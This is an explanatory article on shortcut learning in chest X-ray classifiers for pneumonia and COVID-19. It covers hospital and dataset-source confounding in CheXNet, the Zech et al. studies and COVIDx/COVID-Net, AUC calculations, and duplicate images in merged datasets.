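# Shortcut learning in COVID-19 and pneumonia chest radiograph classifiers

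## Chest radiographs, classifiers and the meaning of a shortcut

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a machine-learning model gets right answers by using a cue its makers didn't intend. In chest radiography, that cue was often a trace of the hospital that took the image. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks to detect COVID-19 in the same way as several published systems. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect, the networks scored 0.992 on new images from the collections used for training, but 0.76 on images from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain, losing about half of their advantage over guessing.

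### What a chest radiograph shows

A chest radiograph is made by passing an X-ray beam through the chest onto a detector. Bone and the heart absorb much of the beam and appear white or pale grey, while air absorbs almost none, so healthy lungs appear dark. Pneumonia is an infection that fills parts of the lung with fluid and inflammatory cells, making them appear paler than the air-filled lung around them. Radiologists call these pale areas opacities. In COVID-19, they often appear in both lungs.

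In practice, pneumonia can be hard to diagnose from an X-ray. Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017), who built the pneumonia classifier CheXNet, note that pneumonia often looks vague, overlaps with other diagnoses and resembles harmless abnormalities, and that radiologists vary considerably in diagnosing it. An infected person's lungs may also look normal, especially when the illness is early or mild. The reference test for COVID-19 is therefore RT-PCR (reverse-transcription polymerase chain reaction), a laboratory test that detects the virus's genetic material in a swab. DeGrave and colleagues suggest that an X-ray classifier might still be useful where RT-PCR tests are scarce, and for patients whose negative result looks wrong.

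Because infection does not always cause visible disease, some images labelled positive by RT-PCR may show no sign of it. A classifier that still ranks nearly every positive image above nearly every negative one is detecting either signs of disease that radiologists cannot see or something other than the disease.

The way staff take a chest radiograph shows in the image, which gives a classifier many possible shortcuts. For a posterior-anterior (PA) image, the patient usually stands with the chest against the detector, and the beam enters through the back. Patients too ill to stand usually get an anterior-posterior (AP) image, often in bed with a portable machine. The detector then lies behind the patient's back, and the beam enters from the front. This puts the heart farther from the detector, so it casts a larger shadow, and the shoulders and collarbones tend to appear in a different part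 of the frame. Radiographers also label the patient's left or right side with a laterality marker, a letter or metal token that appears in the image and differs in style between hospitals.

These features can be related to disease without being signs of it. Sicker patients get AP images more often, so the projection alone carries some information about who has pneumonia.

### Training and testing a classifier

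The classifiers are convolutional neural networks, which pass an image through many layers of small filters. Early layers respond to edges and textures, later ones to larger patterns, and the last layer outputs a number between 0 and 1 that is used as the probability of disease. Training adjusts the filters until these numbers agree with the labels.

CheXNet is a typical case. Rajpurkar and colleagues started from a 121-layer network that already had training on ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs. They trained it further on ChestX-ray14, a collection of 112,120 frontal radiographs of 30,805 patients from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They shrank each image to 224 by 224 pixels, fed the images in batches of 16, and adjusted the network to reduce this loss:

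$$L(X,y) = -w_+\, y \log p(Y=1|X) \; - \; w_-\,(1-y) \log p(Y=0|X)$$

Here $X$ is the image, $y$ is 1 if the label is pneumonia and 0 if not, and $p$ is the probability that the network assigns. To compensate for the rarity of pneumonia, the weight $w_+$ is the share of negative images in the training set and $w_-$ is the share of positive ones. The loss is large for a confident wrong answer and close to zero for a confident right one. The formula has no term for the lungs, so training strengthens any pixel pattern that lowers the loss, whether in the lung or in a corner of the frame.

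Having experts read more than 100,000 images again is expensive, so the team that released ChestX-ray14 used software to extract the names of 14 conditions from the radiologists' written reports. Rajpurkar and colleagues counted an image as positive if pneumonia was among its labels and every other image as negative. But they note that a radiologist who knows the patient has a fever and a cough may properly write "pneumonia" in a report where the image alone would support only a vaguer word. CheXpert, another public collection with 224,314 radiographs, was also labelled by automatic text extraction. In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) suggest that such labelling may be one way shortcuts got into the public collections.

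A chosen threshold turns the network's score into a yes or no. Sensitivity is the share of diseased images that the classifier flags at that threshold, and specificity is the share of disease-free images that it does not flag. Lowering the threshold tends to raise sensitivity and lower specificity. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not depend on a threshold, is the probability that a random diseased image gets a higher score than a random disease-free one.

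Suppose two patients with pneumonia get scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three patients without it get 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a patient who has pneumonia with one who doesn't. The patient with pneumonia has the higher score in every pair except 0.4 and 0.7, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. With a threshold of 0.5, sensitivity would be 1/2 and specificity 2/3. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the fall from 0.992 to 0.76 that DeGrave and colleagues measured cut the networks' margin over guessing by about half, from 0.49 to 0.26.

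A network's measured performance depends on which images are used to test it. Rajpurkar and colleagues randomly split ChestX-ray14 into a training set (28,744 patients), a validation set for choosing the best version of the network (1,672 patients) and a test set (389 patients, 420 images), with no patient in more than one set. This stops the network from scoring well by recognising people, but the test is still internal because its images come from the same hospital, with the same machines and markers, as the training images. An external test uses images from sources absent from training, and the fall in performance from the internal to the external test is called the generalization gap.

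CheXNet's best-known result came from an internal test. Four radiologists independently labelled the 420 images. Rajpurkar and colleagues then compared each radiologist, and the network, with the labels of the others, using the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision (the share of flagged images that are truly positive). The network scored 0.435 and the radiologists averaged 0.387, though one of the four reached 0.442. The difference of 0.051 had a 95% confidence interval from 0.005 to 0.084. All of these F1 scores are low, which is consistent with the disagreement among radiologists.

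A version of CheXNet for all 14 conditions had an AUC of 0.768 for pneumonia, the second lowest of the 14, when measured against labels extracted from reports. Noisy labels probably lower that figure, so any comparison is rough. Still, it is odd that networks trained with only a few hundred COVID-19 images reach 0.99 on a closely related task.

External tests are still the exception. In *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 705 studies that adapted foundation models (broadly pretrained networks meant for reuse on many tasks) to medical images. They could confirm independent external validation in 173 studies (24.5%).

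### What counts as a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as real-world use. In its toy example, a small network sorts pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but it had used only position, so it did no better than guessing once position no longer matched shape. A rule based on shape would also have fitted the training pictures, as would one based on the number of white pixels, because the moons were smaller. Nothing in the pictures indicates that shape was the intended property.

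Shortcut learning differs from overfitting. An overfitted network has learned quirks of individual training images and does badly even on held-out images from the same source, so an internal test exposes the problem. A network that relies on a shortcut passes that test because the cue is just as reliable in the held-out images. Adding more images of the same kind helps reduce overfitting, but those images carry the same cue. Geirhos and colleagues point out that even very large collections contain systematic biases.

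Bellamy, Hernán and Beam (2022), in *A structural characterization of shortcut features for prediction*, start from the reason why a cue goes together with the disease. They draw causal diagrams. An arrow from A to B in such a diagram means, in the definition that Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, use, that forcing A to different values would change the likelihood of B with everything else held constant. Bellamy and colleagues imagine a COVID-19 classifier trained at four hospitals, some of which treat more COVID-19 patients than others, with a watermark on each X-ray that depends on the hospital. Three features of the images then stand in different relations to the infection:

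- Lung opacity follows from the infection at any hospital. It is a non-shortcut feature.
- The watermark goes together with the infection because infected patients tend to end up at particular hospitals. That connection is gone at a fifth hospital with no watermark, so the watermark is a shortcut feature.
- The number of ribs has no connection with the infection and is irrelevant.

In their terms, a shortcut feature has at least one open path to the disease (a chain of arrows along which a statistical association can pass) that does not carry over from the training setting to the place of use. Given enough training data, a network will stop using the ribs. But no amount of data from the four hospitals will separate the watermark from the opacity, because both predict the label there. Separating them requires knowledge of how the images came about. Whether a feature is a shortcut also depends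 on where the model will be used. Under this definition, the watermark would not be a shortcut for a model used only at the four hospitals, as long as patients keep going to the same ones.

The hospital in this example is a confounder, a factor linked to both the diagnosis and the appearance of the image because of how the data arose. The shortcut is the cue in the image that the model relies on, here the watermark. Confounding makes a model more likely to learn a shortcut, but the model does not always learn one.

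Both definitions require the cue to fail somewhere else, but some unwanted cues don't. Patients with a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, often get a chest drain, a tube visible on the radiograph. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues trained pneumothorax classifiers on 24,000 CheXpert images. On held-out CheXpert images, the AUC was 0.85 when every positive image showed a drain and 0.77 when none did. On NIH images, used as an external test, the AUCs were 0.81 and 0.66. The drain seems to help at the new hospital too, but doctors most need the tool for untreated patients, who have no drain.

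A definition that covers such cases has to mention the model's purpose. Under this broader definition, a shortcut is a cue that the model uses and that predicts the label in the data at hand, but that is not the disease evidence the model's developers want it to use.

The drain figures don't quite prove that the model uses the cue, because a large collapse may be both easier to see and more likely to get a drain. A network encodes a cue if one can read the cue from its internal activations, but it uses the cue only if changing the cue changes the prediction. A network can encode a cue without using it, since networks extract far more from an image than they need. According to *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2024), the features a model uses depend on how reliably they indicate the label and how easily the model can extract them.

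Palepu and Beam (2022), in *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features*, tested directly whether a network uses a shortcut. They assigned a symbol to each of five chest findings and stamped the symbols onto training radiographs, so that about 81% of the images carried the right symbols, 9% the wrong ones and 10% none. The trained network's average AUC was 1.000 when every positive test image carried the matching symbol and 0.001 when every negative image carried it instead, which means that in the second test the network ranked almost every negative image above almost every positive one. A network trained on unstamped radiographs scored about 0.87 in both tests, so it made no real use of the symbols, even though its activations may have encoded them.

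The network trained on stamped images scored 0.872 on radiographs without symbols, matching the network trained on clean images. It had learned to recognise the findings, but a symbol outweighed them whenever one was present. Palepu and Beam acknowledge that the link they planted was probably stronger than any in a typical collection.

### From CheXNet to the COVID-19 audits

CheXNet appeared in November 2017. In 2018 Zech and colleagues published a study of pneumonia classifiers across three hospital systems. According to Geirhos and colleagues, the study found that a network could identify the hospital system with near-perfect accuracy. The first COVID-19 classifiers, including COVID-Net and COVIDX-Net, came out in March 2020, within weeks of the first public image collections. DeGrave and colleagues posted their audit of such models on 14 September 2020, and *Nature Machine Intelligence*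 published it in 2021. When the journal version came out, the University of Washington's computer science school, the Allen School (2021), reported that at least one of the faulty models, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals. It was unclear whether anyone there used it on patients or only for research, but DeGrave believed that clinical use of these models was rare or nonexistent.

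## Pneumonia classifiers that could tell the hospital

CheXNet's test images came from the same hospital as its training images, so its scores didn't show how well such a network would perform on images from other hospitals. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, using 158,323 frontal chest radiographs from three American hospital systems. Of these, 112,120 came from the NIH Clinical Center collection that CheXNet had used, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and 3,807 from the Indiana University Network for Patient Care. As far as the team knew, nobody had yet tested whether neural networks for radiology performed as well on images from outside hospitals.

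The team rebuilt CheXNet with the same 121-layer design (DenseNet-121), pretraining and image size. The network predicted nine findings at once, but the study was only concerned with pneumonia and included the other eight to help training. The team trained one version on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. They assigned 70% of patients at these two sites to training, 10% to tuning and 20% to testing, and kept all the Indiana images for external tests of the pneumonia networks.

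The share of images labelled positive for pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. These are the AUCs for pneumonia:

| Training images | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

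Zech and colleagues compared internal and external scores in five cases. The external score was significantly lower in three: the NIH network at Mount Sinai, the Mount Sinai network at the NIH, and the pooled network in Indiana. The two single-site networks did not score significantly lower in Indiana, but Indiana had only 39 positive images. The 95% confidence interval for the NIH network there was 0.644 to 0.807, so wide that a sizeable drop could have gone undetected.

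The pooled network's score fell the most, from 0.931 to 0.815. Yet it also did better in Indiana than either of the other networks, and its 0.815 there is slightly above its 0.805 at Mount Sinai and well above its 0.733 at the NIH. So there is no sign that it classified Indiana's radiographs worse than those from the hospitals it trained on. The 0.931 is the odd score, because it is well above the network's score at either of those hospitals alone.

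### How a pooled score can exceed both of its parts

When a test set pools two hospitals, many of the positive-negative pairs behind the AUC contain one image from each hospital, and a network can get those right by recognising the hospital. Mount Sinai had 14,515 positive and 27,881 negative images, and the NIH had 1,353 and 110,767. Those counts give the following mix of pairs:

| Positive image | Negative image | Share of pairs | Score from hospital alone | Score from hospital plus the network's single-site AUCs |
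|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | NIH | 73.1% | 1 | 1 |
| Mount Sinai | Mount Sinai | 18.4% | 0.5 | 0.805 |
| NIH | NIH | 6.8% | 0.5 | 0.733 |
| NIH | Mount Sinai | 1.7% | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs | | 100% | 0.857 | 0.929 |

The fourth column describes a rule that ignores the X-ray and gives every Mount Sinai image the same high score and every NIH image the same low one. Let TPR be the share of positive images with the high score, and FPR the share of negative images with it. The positive image wins a pair with probability TPR(1 − FPR). Ties count as half a win, and they occur when both images have the high score or both have the low one. Therefore

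$$\text{AUC} = \text{TPR}(1-\text{FPR}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\text{TPR}\cdot\text{FPR} + (1-\text{TPR})(1-\text{FPR})\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}(1+\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})$$

Here TPR is 14,515/15,868, or 0.915, and FPR is 27,881/138,648, or 0.201, which gives an AUC of 0.857. Zech and colleagues added the same calculation after outside review of their analysis and got 0.861 on the held-out test images, where the mix of patients was slightly different. Both figures are higher than any score the three networks achieved at a single hospital, even though the rule ignores the lungs. If all the positive images came from one hospital and all the negative ones from another, as was nearly the case in some COVID-19 training sets, the rule would have an AUC of 1.

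The last column adds the pooled network's actual ability to rank patients within each hospital. The result, 0.929, almost matches the measured 0.931. Given its scores within each hospital, the network could reach 0.931 only by correctly ranking about 98% or more of the pairs with a Mount Sinai positive and an NIH negative.

Some of that separation didn't depend on learning the two hospitals' pneumonia rates. The network trained only at Mount Sinai could not have learned that NIH images were rarely positive, yet it scored 0.862 on the pooled test, above its score at either site. The same back-calculation suggests that it ranked roughly 90% of the cross-hospital pairs correctly. This may be because Mount Sinai's patients were sicker. Labels for consolidation (lung filled with fluid or other material) appeared on 59.7% of their images, against 4.2% at the NIH. But training on both hospitals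 raised the share of correctly ranked pairs from about 90% to at least 98%, while the score within Mount Sinai hardly moved, from 0.802 to 0.805, so the gain came from recognizing the hospital rather than from reading lungs better.

Zech and colleagues simulated screening by setting the threshold on each test set so that the network detected about 95% of positive images. On the pooled test set, the network then correctly classified 70.6% of negative images. With a separate threshold for each hospital, that figure was 45.1% at Mount Sinai, 23.4% at the NIH and 23.0% in Indiana. In Indiana, the network detected 38 of the 39 positive images but raised about 2,900 false alarms among the 3,768 negative ones. A hospital that bought the system based on the pooled result would expect false alarms on about 30% of negative images but might get them on nearly 80%.

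### Changing the prevalence on purpose

The pooled score fits the idea that the network exploited the difference in pneumonia rates, but the two hospitals also differed in many other ways. Zech and colleagues therefore built five training cohorts in which they set the rates. Each had 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH. Overall, 5% of the patients in each cohort had pneumonia, and the rate was the same for men and women. The cohorts differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals.

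In the preprint, *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), the team's results show that the internal test sets had engineered rates too. The formula above then gives the AUC that the hospital alone would earn in each cohort:

| Cohort | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC from hospital alone (calculated) | Network, internal test | Network, Indiana |
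|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai Severe | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.758 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| Mount Sinai Mild | 9% | 1% | 0.711 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| Balanced | 5% | 5% | 0.500 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| NIH Mild | 1% | 9% | 0.711 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| NIH Severe | 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.758 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia was equally common at Mount Sinai and the NIH, the internal and external scores were almost the same. As the rates moved apart, the internal score rose, and it exceeded the external score at Indiana by 0.258 in the Mount Sinai Severe cohort. The effect did not require an exaggerated imbalance. In the unaltered data, pneumonia was about 28 times as common at Mount Sinai as at the NIH, between the ninefold difference in the mild cohorts and the 99-fold difference in the severe ones.

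This is the study's best evidence that pneumonia networks use the hospital an image came from to make predictions. The cohorts do differ in more than prevalence, because nearly all the positive examples in Mount Sinai Severe come from Mount Sinai, which has its own patients and its own way of labelling them. But Mount Sinai's patients and labelling can't be the whole explanation, because the NIH Severe cohort reverses this imbalance and still shows a large gap, 0.849 against 0.683.

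The inflated internal scores are well established, but it is only likely that the imbalance also made the networks worse at a new hospital. All four unbalanced networks scored lower in Indiana than the balanced one did, as one would expect if their predictions depended less on the lungs. With only 39 positive images, however, the intervals overlap (0.552 to 0.730 for Mount Sinai Severe and 0.645 to 0.819 for Balanced).

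### Why the recorded rates differed

A 28-fold difference in pneumonia between two hospitals is surprising, and Zech and colleagues list it among their concerns. They offer two explanations.

The patients were one difference between the three sites. Mount Sinai's averaged 63.2 years of age, compared with 46.9 at the NIH and 49.6 in Indiana. Of the 39,574 Mount Sinai images with a recorded scanner type, 31,838 came from portable machines, which were used mostly for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Indiana's images all came from outpatients. The NIH collection doesn't record which patients were inpatients, but the team thought it probably included many outpatients.

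The labels also differed between the sources. The team's software for Mount Sinai marked an image as positive whenever the radiologist explicitly raised pneumonia as a possibility. The NIH labels came from different software with stricter rules, and Indiana's curators assigned labels by hand after reading the reports. Radiologists also differ in how readily they mention a possible diagnosis.

Mistakes by the Mount Sinai software seem to explain little of the difference. The team labelled 405 reports by hand, trained the software on 283 and tested it on the other 122. According to the preprint, the software correctly identified 34 of the 41 reports that were positive for pneumonia and 74 of the 81 that were negative. At those error rates, missed cases and false positives nearly cancel out, and hand labelling would give a rate of about 34% where the software recorded 34.2%. The high figure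 must then come from the patients or from what counted as positive.

Zech and colleagues couldn't separate these two causes, but recognising the hospital lowers the network's loss in either case. If Mount Sinai's images are positive more often because its radiologists mention pneumonia more readily, the network has partly learned a reporting habit. Its probabilities then fit only one hospital. The team measured this with the calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted probabilities are correctly spread. It was 0.047 for the Mount Sinai network on NIH images and 10.4 for the NIH network on Mount Sinai images.

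### What gives the hospital away

A network can exploit a hospital's pneumonia rate only if it can identify the hospital from the image. Zech and colleagues tested this by training a separate network to identify the hospital system. It correctly classified 22,050 of 22,062 held-out images from the NIH (99.95%), 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai (99.98%) and 737 of 771 from Indiana (95.59%). They also found that the hospital accounted for more of the variation in the image features than pneumonia did.

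Images from different departments of one hospital were just as easy to tell apart. Another network identified whether Mount Sinai's portable radiographs came from inpatient wards or the emergency department, and classified all 6,254 test images correctly. The team found out why only afterwards, by inspecting the images manually. The wards used Konica Minolta machines and the emergency department used Fujifilm. The hospital's archive stored the emergency images in inverted greyscale, with air in white, and they had distinctive text about laterality and the use of a portable scanner.

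Pneumonia was more common on the wards, at 41.1% against 32.8%, so the department could in principle serve as a shortcut. But by the same formula, a rule based on department alone would have an AUC of about 0.51, barely better than chance, because the rates are fairly close and over 90% of the images came from the wards. A network can therefore recognise a source well and still gain little from doing so. The team worried about hospitals where one scanner serves intensive care and another serves outpatients. The gap in disease rates could be much wider there, and developing a model for a single hospital would not remove the problem.

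The team then asked which parts of an image identified the hospital. The last convolutional layer of the network divides the radiograph into a grid of 7 by 7 regions. Normally the network averages over the grid before it gives its answer. Zech and colleagues instead applied the final step to each region separately, which gives a probability for each hospital from that region's activations:

$$P(\text{NIH} \mid \text{region } i,j) = \frac{e^{Y_{ij,\text{NIH}}}}{e^{Y_{ij,\text{NIH}}} + e^{Y_{ij,\text{Mount Sinai}}} + e^{Y_{ij,\text{Indiana}}}}$$

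$Y$ is the network's raw score for a hospital in the region at row $i$ and column $j$. Across 100 NIH images, the network assigned the NIH a probability of at least 95% in an average of 35.7 of the 49 regions, with counts ranging from 21 to all 49. The corners contributed especially strongly, and in individual images the peak often lay on the metal laterality token that technicians place there. The regions are approximate, because each activation also draws on pixels beyond its own square, but the signal was clearly not confined to the token. The team suspected that it came from differences in how hospitals take, process and compress their images.

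Later work supports these findings. In *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, Dack and Dai (2025) trained networks to identify which of four public collections an image came from: the NIH's, CheXpert from Stanford, MIMIC-CXR from Boston or PadChest from Spain. They took 100,000 frontal images from each collection and saved them at the same size with the same compression. They cropped each image to the lungs and put black patches over the top corners, where markers usually sit. Their best network still reached an F1 score of 99.28%, while guessing would give about 25%. When they blacked out everything except the heart, the lungs and the large vessels between them, it reached 98.96%.

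Even from thin white outlines of the organs, a network could identify the source collection with 88.62% accuracy. The outlines contain no grey levels, so the network can't have used scanner texture directly. Differences in the patients' build or posture, or in how the outlining software handled each collection, might explain the result. A difference in projection doesn't seem to be necessary either. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, restricted the same four collections to PA images and report that a network could identify the source with near-perfect accuracy.

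### The story of the metal token

The token became the best-known detail of the 2018 study, but retellings give it a role the study didn't establish. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that learned to identify hospitals, for example by detecting a metal token, and combined this with each hospital's pneumonia rate "without learning much about pneumonia at all". Mahmood, Shrestha and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Spurious Correlations With Sanity Tests for Artificial Intelligence Guided Radiology Systems*, write that the pneumonia system had learned to identify metal tokens. Palepu and Beam, who cite Geirhos and colleagues for the example, write that the model relied on watermarks that indicate the hospital.

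The maps that highlight the token came from the network that Zech and colleagues trained to identify the hospital, a task for which the token is a useful cue. The pooled score and the rise in internal scores with the engineered difference in rates show that the pneumonia networks exploited the hospital's pneumonia rate, but they don't show which cue those networks used to identify the hospital. Most regions of the image carried that information, so the token may have played a large part or almost none. Mount Sinai's *Artificial Intelligence May Fall Short When Analyzing Data Across Multiple Health Systems* (2018), the press release for the study, attributes the networks' advantage to prevalence and doesn't mention tokens.

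The pooled network still scored 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.815 within Indiana, so the claim that it learned hardly anything about pneumonia also goes too far. Knowing the hospital doesn't help rank two patients from the same one, which means the hospital's overall pneumonia rate can't explain those scores. Other cues, such as signs of a portable scan, may account for part of them.

Zech's blog post *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?* provides some evidence, outside the published study, that a network trained to detect disease gave weight to markers. The post shows heatmaps from a network trained on NIH images. For one patient, the network put the risk of pneumonia at 2.4%, higher than for 88% of the collection. The heatmap showed positive weight on the word "PORTABLE", the laterality markers and the edges of the image, and strong negative weight on the suspicious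 area in the upper right lung. In another heatmap, the lower edges of the frame contributed most.

These are a few selected images, and all the training data came from the NIH, so a marker could at most indicate a scanner or a department. Zech and colleagues do not report testing the popular version directly by covering the tokens, or swapping them between hospitals, and measuring the change in the pneumonia score.

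## How COVID-19 training sets tied the diagnosis to the image source

The pneumonia networks of Zech and colleagues could improve their predictions by recognising the hospital, because Mount Sinai recorded pneumonia about 28 times as often as the NIH did. Many COVID-19 training sets from 2020 were even more lopsided, with every image from one collection showing a patient with COVID-19 and every image from another showing someone without it. This happened because researchers used whatever images they could find in the first months of the pandemic.

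### Positive images from journals and teaching websites

Hospitals took radiographs of COVID-19 patients from the start of the pandemic, but few released them. Researchers needed approval from each hospital's review board, and many doctors hesitated to share even anonymised images. Cohen, Morrison and Dao (2020) instead gathered images that were already public, as they describe in *COVID-19 Image Data Collection*. They copied some from websites where radiologists post instructive cases, such as Radiopaedia and Figure 1, and extracted others from the PDF files of journal articles. On 25 March 2020, their GitHub collection held 123 frontal radiographs, 100 of them from patients with COVID-19.

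In a second paper with the same main title, Cohen, Morrison and colleagues (2020) counted 679 frontal radiographs from 412 people in 26 countries by September. Of these radiographs, 468 came from people with COVID-19, and most of the rest showed other lung infections. In *On the Composition and Limitations of Publicly Available COVID-19 X-Ray Imaging Datasets*, Garcia Santa Cruz, Sölter and colleagues (2020) counted only 20 images without findings that August.

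An image from a journal or website can differ from one that comes straight from a hospital archive, because someone may have resized, cropped or compressed it. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they had no control over this processing. They argue that the signs of disease must have survived it, since the images would otherwise have been no use in a publication. That seems right, but the processing can also leave traces that a network can learn along with the signs of disease.

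The collection was also unrepresentative of patients. Doctors tend to publish clear or unusual cases, and the mix of diagnoses varied by region. COVID-19 accounted for 91 of the 123 patients from Southern Europe but only 1 of the 42 from Australia and New Zealand. Its share also varied by projection, from 59% of back-to-front (PA) images to 84% of front-to-back images taken with the patient lying down. Cohen and colleagues call their collection "very biased and unbalanced" and warn against treating it as a typical benchmark.

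### Negative images from before the pandemic

A COVID-19 classifier also needs images of people without the disease. Large public collections from before 2020 were the obvious source, because a radiograph from 2017 cannot show COVID-19 and can be labeled negative without testing the patient.

Many researchers took their negatives from ChestX-ray14, the NIH collection behind CheXNet. *Early Screening of SARS-CoV-2 by Intelligent Analysis of X-Ray Images* (2020), for example, used 1,152 images for training and testing, divided equally among four classes: COVID-19, other pneumonia, infiltration (a vaguer term for abnormal paleness in the lung) and no finding. The 288 COVID-19 images came from Cohen's collection of web images, and the images without findings came from the NIH. A network could therefore separate these two classes perfectly by identifying the source of each image.

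COVID-19 papers also used a set of more than 5,000 radiographs from the Guangzhou Women and Children's Medical Center in China, publicly available on the data-science platform Kaggle. It was the pre-pandemic collection they used most often, according to Garcia Santa Cruz, Bossa and colleagues (2021) in *Public Covid-19 X-ray datasets and their impact on model bias*. The patients were between one and five years old, and two experts had labelled each image as normal, bacterial pneumonia or viral pneumonia.

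Young children's chests are smaller than adults' and proportioned differently. The youngest patient with a recorded age in Cohen's collection was 20, and the average was 54, so the two groups did not overlap in age. A classifier trained on this pair of collections could reach a near-perfect score by recognising children.

Some researchers may not have known that their controls were children. *Revealing transparency gaps in publicly available COVID-19 datasets*, a later review of 192 datasets by Alderman, Charalambides and colleagues, found unacknowledged old paediatric radiographs in some of them. Only 43% of the datasets reported patients' ages.

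### COVIDx and COVID-Net

The best-known merged dataset was COVIDx. Wang, Lin and Wong (2020), of the University of Waterloo and the company DarwinAI, built it to train the classifier they present in *COVID-Net*. The version in their paper has 13,975 images from 13,870 patients, but only 358 of the images, from 266 patients, show COVID-19. They combined five repositories and took these cases from each:

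| Repository | COVID-19 | Other pneumonia | No pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's collection | yes | yes | |
| Figure 1 dataset | yes | | |
| ActualMed dataset | yes | | |
| Kaggle COVID-19 radiography database | yes | | |
| RSNA Pneumonia Detection Challenge | | yes | yes |

The RSNA (Radiological Society of North America) images are a subset of ChestX-ray14 that radiologists relabelled for a competition. They made up all the images without pneumonia and the great majority of those with other types of pneumonia, but none of those with COVID-19.

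Of the five collections, only Cohen's contributed both positive and negative images. Even in September 2020 it had only 211 frontal images without a COVID-19 diagnosis, while COVIDx had 13,617 negatives in total. A rule that labelled every RSNA image negative and every other image positive would therefore have misclassified at most about 1.5% of the negatives and none of the positives.

The builders of COVIDx could have slightly weakened the link between diagnosis and image source. Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues note that the Figure 1 and ActualMed datasets also contained images labelled as having no finding, but COVIDx took only their COVID-19 cases, according to the list in *COVID-Net*. Wang and colleagues did avoid the age problem in the Kaggle radiography database, whose controls were the Guangzhou children, by taking only its COVID-19 images.

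COVID-Net classifies a radiograph as showing COVID-19, another infection or no infection. Wang and colleagues designed a first version by hand, then had a program search for a better network that had to detect at least 80% of COVID-19 cases and be right in at least 80% of its COVID-19 predictions. They pretrained the resulting network on ImageNet, then trained it on COVIDx for 22 passes through the data, adjusting each batch so that the classes were better balanced.

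COVID-Net classified 93.3% of the test images correctly. Its sensitivity was 91% for COVID-19, 94% for other infections and 95% for normal chests, and 98.9% of its COVID-19 predictions were right. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 100 images per class, with 91 true COVID-19 detections and one false positive. Having so few false positives is impressive, but the same result would be expected from a network that recognises RSNA images.

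Recognising the source can't explain all of COVID-Net's 93.3% accuracy, though. A rule based only on whether an image came from the RSNA could classify every COVID-19 image correctly, but it would do no better than chance between the other two classes, so it would be right on about 67% of the test images. To do better, COVID-Net had to separate pneumonia from normal chests among images that came mostly from the same source. It may have used the appearance of the lungs, or relied partly on cues such as the projection. In either case, its success at that task doesn't show how it detected COVID-19.

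To check whether COVID-Net relied on shortcuts, Wang and colleagues used an explanation method called GSInquire to mark the image areas that mattered most to the network. They showed several COVID-19 images in which the marked areas lay mainly in the lungs, and concluded that COVID-Net did not rely on improper information such as symbols or imaging artefacts. They also suggested that the marked areas might help doctors discover new visual signs of the infection. A few images are weak evidence for either claim. Wang and colleagues also wrote that COVID-Net was by no means ready for production.

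*COVID-Net CXR-2* (2021) later introduced a larger version of the benchmark, with 16,656 patients from at least 51 countries. Adding countries makes a dataset more varied, but it doesn't separate the disease from the image source unless individual sources contribute both positive and negative images.

### Copies on both sides of the test

Merging repositories also risked duplicating images, because many of them already contained each other's images. The Kaggle radiography database, which Chowdhury and colleagues describe in *Can AI help in screening Viral and COVID-19 pneumonia?* (2020), included 134 COVID-19 images from Cohen's collection, 60 from 43 journal articles and 32 from Radiopaedia. They compared the new images with Cohen's to avoid duplicates. But Cohen's collection kept adding images from the same websites and journals, and COVIDx then drew on both collections.

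Wang and colleagues removed images that had the same source address, but this misses a case posted at two addresses. Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues found two COVIDx entries with different patient numbers that both describe a 28-year-old man with a temperature of 39.1°C, a six-day history of fever and a friend with similar symptoms. The clinical notes match almost word for word, so both entries very likely describe the same person.

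If copies of the same image are in both the training set and the test set, a network can classify the test copy correctly by memorising the training copy. An internal test can't expose this overfitting, because some of the held-out images aren't new. The copies inflate the score on top of anything the network gains from recognising the source.

The 2021 review by Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues cites two papers that combined Cohen's collection with a Kaggle dataset containing the same cases under another name. It also cites Gomes and colleagues, who trained on Cohen's collection and validated on images from Hannover Medical School. Cohen's collection already included the Hannover images, so this was not an external test.

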